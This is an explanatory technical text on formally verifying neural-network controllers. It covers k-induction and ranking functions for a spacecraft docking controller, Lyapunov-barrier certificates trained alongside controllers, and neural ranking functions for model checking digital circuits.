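For the docking spacecraft, Mandal and colleagues changed the controller to suit the method. The network from an earlier benchmark had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verifying it took a long time, and in many regions the solver returned a counterexample for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the craft starts almost at rest, about half a metre from its partner along each axis. It moves steadily away and turns back only after many steps. Such a controller may still dock every time, but a proof that covers only a few steps can't show it.

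They therefore trained a new network with several changes:

- They cut each hidden layer from 256 to 20 neurons and replaced the smooth activation function with ReLU.
- They reduced the starting distance in training from 150 metres to 5, and the docking distance from 0.5 metres to 0.25.
- They removed two inputs, the current speed and the speed limit, because these seemed to encourage irregular paths. The network still receives the velocity along each axis.
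- They rewarded the craft for reducing its Manhattan distance to the partner, |x| + |y|, which is piecewise linear, unlike the ordinary distance.

From the same start, the new controller flies almost directly to its partner.

The distance still doesn't fall at every step, since a craft moving away needs time to brake. Mandal and colleagues therefore tried to prove the weaker property that after k steps, either the Manhattan distance or the speed (also measured as a sum of absolute values) is lower by more than a small amount ε. If this holds, the craft can't move away, or keep its distance, forever. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to fall by more than ε every k steps and would eventually be negative, which is impossible.

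They considered positions up to 25 metres from the partner along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. They divided this space into 25 regions and split a region further whenever the solver ran out of time, which produced 71 regions in total. The solver returned UNSAT for all 71, with k between 1 and 12. Half the regions took under two seconds, but the slowest took more than an hour, and regions near the goal were the hardest.

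Mandal and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that the craft docks. They say one must also prove that whenever the craft moves closer in one step, its distance falls by more than ε within some number of steps. They left this proof to future work.

As printed, the two properties don't rule out a cycle, even together. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the craft never docks because it alternates between a far state, with a distance of 5 and a speed of 0.1, and a near state, with a distance of 4.9 and a speed of 0.2. From the far state, the distance falls by 0.1 in one step, which satisfies both properties. From the near state, the speed falls by 0.1, which satisfies the first property, and the second doesn't apply because the craft isn't moving closer. There is no sign that the trained controller does this, and the physics may forbid it.

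The proof also covers only states within the chosen limits. A craft that starts near the edge and moves outwards could leave the region before it slows enough to turn round.

### A quantity that falls at every step

The alternating craft gets past both conditions because its distance and speed take turns falling. A single quantity can't do this. If a function V assigns a number to each state, then its changes around a loop from xj to xk = xj add up to

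(V(xj+1) − V(xj)) + … + (V(xk) − V(xk−1)) = V(xk) − V(xj) = 0

so V can't fall at every step of the loop.

A ranking function can prove that no such cycle exists. It is a function V that never goes below some fixed number and falls by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 on every step from a non-good state. If a system has one, it can't have a cycle without good states, or a run that avoids good states forever without repeating, because V would eventually fall below its lower limit.

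The fixed amount ε is essential. For the point that creeps towards 1 and should reach 2, the remaining distance 2 − x falls at every step and never goes below zero, but the decreases shrink from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and so on, and the point never reaches 2.

With a gain of 1.9, the overshooting controller has the ranking function V(x) = |x|. When the controller isn't at its limit, each step reduces |x| by 10%, which is at least 0.01 because non-good positions are at least 0.1 from zero. When it is at its limit, each step reduces |x| by more than 0.05. Since V starts at 1 or less, falls by at least 0.01 per step, and can't go below 0.1 while the state is non-good, a run can take at most 0.9/0.01 = 90 steps among the non-good states.

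The true maximum is 15 steps. The logarithm of |x| gives a better bound, 21 steps, because it falls by at least 0.105 at each step. But the logarithm isn't piecewise linear, so most neural-network verifiers couldn't check it.

To check a candidate V, a solver looks for one step from a non-good state in which V doesn't fall by at least ε. The query contains the controller once and V twice, for the states before and after the step. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the check for the overshooting controller needs six ReLUs, compared with 32 for k-induction at k = 17. With a gain of 1.99, k-induction would need 322 ReLUs, while the ranking-function check would still need six, with ε reduced to 0.001.

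In principle, k-induction and ranking functions prove the same things when V is bounded above and below. If k-induction succeeds, let V(x) be the length of the longest non-good path from x, or 0 if x is good. This length is below k and falls by at least 1 per step, so V is a ranking function. Conversely, if a ranking function stays between m and M on the non-good states, k-induction succeeds for any k above (M − m)/ε + 1. The practical difficulty is the size of the query for k-induction and finding V for ranking functions.

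### Dividing the space into cells

One way to construct V is to cut the state space into small cells and draw an arrow from one cell to another if some state in the first can move to some state in the second. If the graph has no cycle outside the goal and no arrow leaves the region, every run reaches the goal. The length of the longest path from each cell to the goal is then a ranking function.

Mandal and colleagues tried this for the spacecraft but kept finding longer and longer cycles, even after dividing the cells further. A cycle of cells needn't contain a cycle of states, because the state that enters a cell may differ from the one that makes the next move possible.

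For example, the overshooting controller with a gain of 1.9 moves 0.29 to −0.261 and −0.29 to 0.261. With cells of width 0.1, the cell from 0.2 to 0.3 and the cell from −0.3 to −0.2 therefore have arrows to each other, which form a cycle even though every run gets closer to zero. Cells of width 0.01 remove all such cycles, because each step then leads to a cell nearer to zero. Only 200 of these cells are needed to cover the range from −1 to 1, but the spacecraft's state has four numbers, and dividing the range of each into 200 would give 1.6 billion cells.

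Mandal and colleagues had no more success with two methods that compute sets of states, one forwards from the start and one backwards from the goal.

### Training a network to be the ranking function

Another option is to train a second neural network as V. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, did this for the docking spacecraft and covered safety at the same time. A Lyapunov function is control theory's version of a ranking function, a kind of energy that runs down as the system approaches its goal. A barrier function separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Their certificate V does both jobs with two thresholds, α > β:

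- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state
- if x is outside the goal and V(x) ≤ β, then V falls by at least ε in the next step

A run starts with V at or below β. V keeps falling until the run reaches the goal, so V can't rise to α and the craft never enters an unsafe state. If V has a lower limit, it can't fall forever, so the craft must reach the goal.

The threshold β acts as a learned invariant, since V needs to fall only in states where it is at most β, and cycles outside those states don't matter. For example, plain k-induction failed at every k for the overshooting controller with a gain of 2 and starts between 0.95 and 1. Let V(x) = 1 − x outside the goal and −10 inside it, and let β = 0.05. The only non-good states with V at or below β are then the starting positions, and each of them reaches the goal in the next step, so V falls.

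Training uses a penalty that is zero when the conditions hold. For a sampled state x with successor x', the main part is

ReLU(V(x') − V(x) + margin)

which vanishes only if V falls by at least the margin. Mandal and colleagues trained with a margin of 0.0001 but required the verifier to confirm a fall of only ε = 0.0000001, which left some room for error between the samples.

Training adjusts the controller and the certificate together until the total penalty is zero. The verifier Marabou then searches the whole region for a state that breaks a condition. If it finds one, the training program adds nearby points to the data and trains again. The loop ends when Marabou finds no violations, or after 12 hours.

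The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each for the controller and two of 30 each for the certificate. By the count above, one check involves 40 + 2 × 60 = 160 hidden neurons. In simulation, controllers took about 50 steps or more on average to dock, and 50 copies of this controller, one per step, would have 2,000 hidden neurons.

Even so, the basic method almost always failed. Mandal and colleagues ran five trials on each of five starting squares, which extended from 1 to 5 metres from the centre in each direction. Only one of the 25 trials produced a verified certificate, and it was for the smallest square.

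Fixing V by hand at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region helped. The network then learns V only for the remaining states, the condition on unsafe states holds automatically, and every step into the goal counts as a decrease in V. With this change, the method worked for squares up to 3 metres from the centre, but not for 4 or 5.

To cover a larger starting area, they linked several controllers. The innermost one brings the craft to the goal from a small square. The next starts from a larger square and only has to bring the craft to a state where the first controller's certificate is at most its β. A simple program switches from each controller to the next one inwards. The value of V may increase at a switch, but the number of remaining stages falls each time and never rises, so the program can't switch back and forth forever. With five stages, the starting square extended 11 metres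 from the centre, and training and verification took a little over 5.7 hours.

This proves docking, which the k-induction study didn't achieve, but only for controllers trained together with their certificates. It doesn't cover a controller that an engineer already has. The engineer could keep that controller fixed and train only V, but a counterexample might then mean that either V or the controller is wrong.

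The guaranteed docking time is also very long. With ε at one ten-millionth, V could take ten million steps to fall by 1, although the simulated craft docked in far fewer. Such a small ε also leaves little margin for rounding errors. If an error in the controller's output raised the next value of V by more than ε, V would no longer be guaranteed to fall.

### Ranking functions for hardware

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues) uses trained networks as ranking functions for digital circuits. The circuits themselves aren't learned, but the paper shows how the method handles good events that must happen again and again.

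One of their examples is a buffer with a counter c that goes up from 0 to 7, then down to 0, then up again. Suppose the buffer must be full (c = 7) again and again. A suitable ranking function is

- V = 8 + c while the counter is going down
- V = 8 − c while it is going up

From c = 6 on the way down, V is 14. It falls by one at each step, reaching 8 when the buffer is empty, and keeps falling until the buffer is full, 13 steps after the start. V then jumps back up, which is allowed because the good event has just happened.

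For other requirements, Giacobbe and colleagues combine the circuit with an automaton, as MoAT does for programs. The automaton visits its marked states infinitely often only if the requirement is violated. V must then fall on every step from a marked state and never rise on any other step, so no run can visit marked states infinitely often. For the buffer, the automaton guesses at some point that the buffer will never be full again and stays in a marked state as long as the guess holds.

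They train V on random runs of the combined system, with a separate set of weights for each state of the automaton. Before the check, they convert the weights to integers. The circuit also computes with integers, so the solver checks exactly the arithmetic the circuit performs, and rounding isn't a problem.

The method was tested on 194 verification problems. For time limits under five hours, it solved on average 60% more of them than the academic tool ABC, 34% more than nuXmv, and 11% more than the leading commercial tool. It was also faster than the academic tools on 67% of the problems. Checking a ranking function requires examining only one step of the circuit, which helps explain why small networks could compete with mature model checkers.

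*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* later added learned invariants to neural model checking, so the method can also prove safety properties. For systems with infinitely many states, *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with Rlive, CAV 2025 Artifact* (2025) provides a version of the rlive algorithm. This version solved more benchmarks than the previous best method and took less time, although the previous method did better on some problems.

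*Pono 2.0* (2026) describes a general model checker that now supports liveness as well as safety and includes k-induction. The checker accepts models with real numbers, so an engineer could enter a ReLU controller directly, but k-induction would still need a copy of the network for every step.
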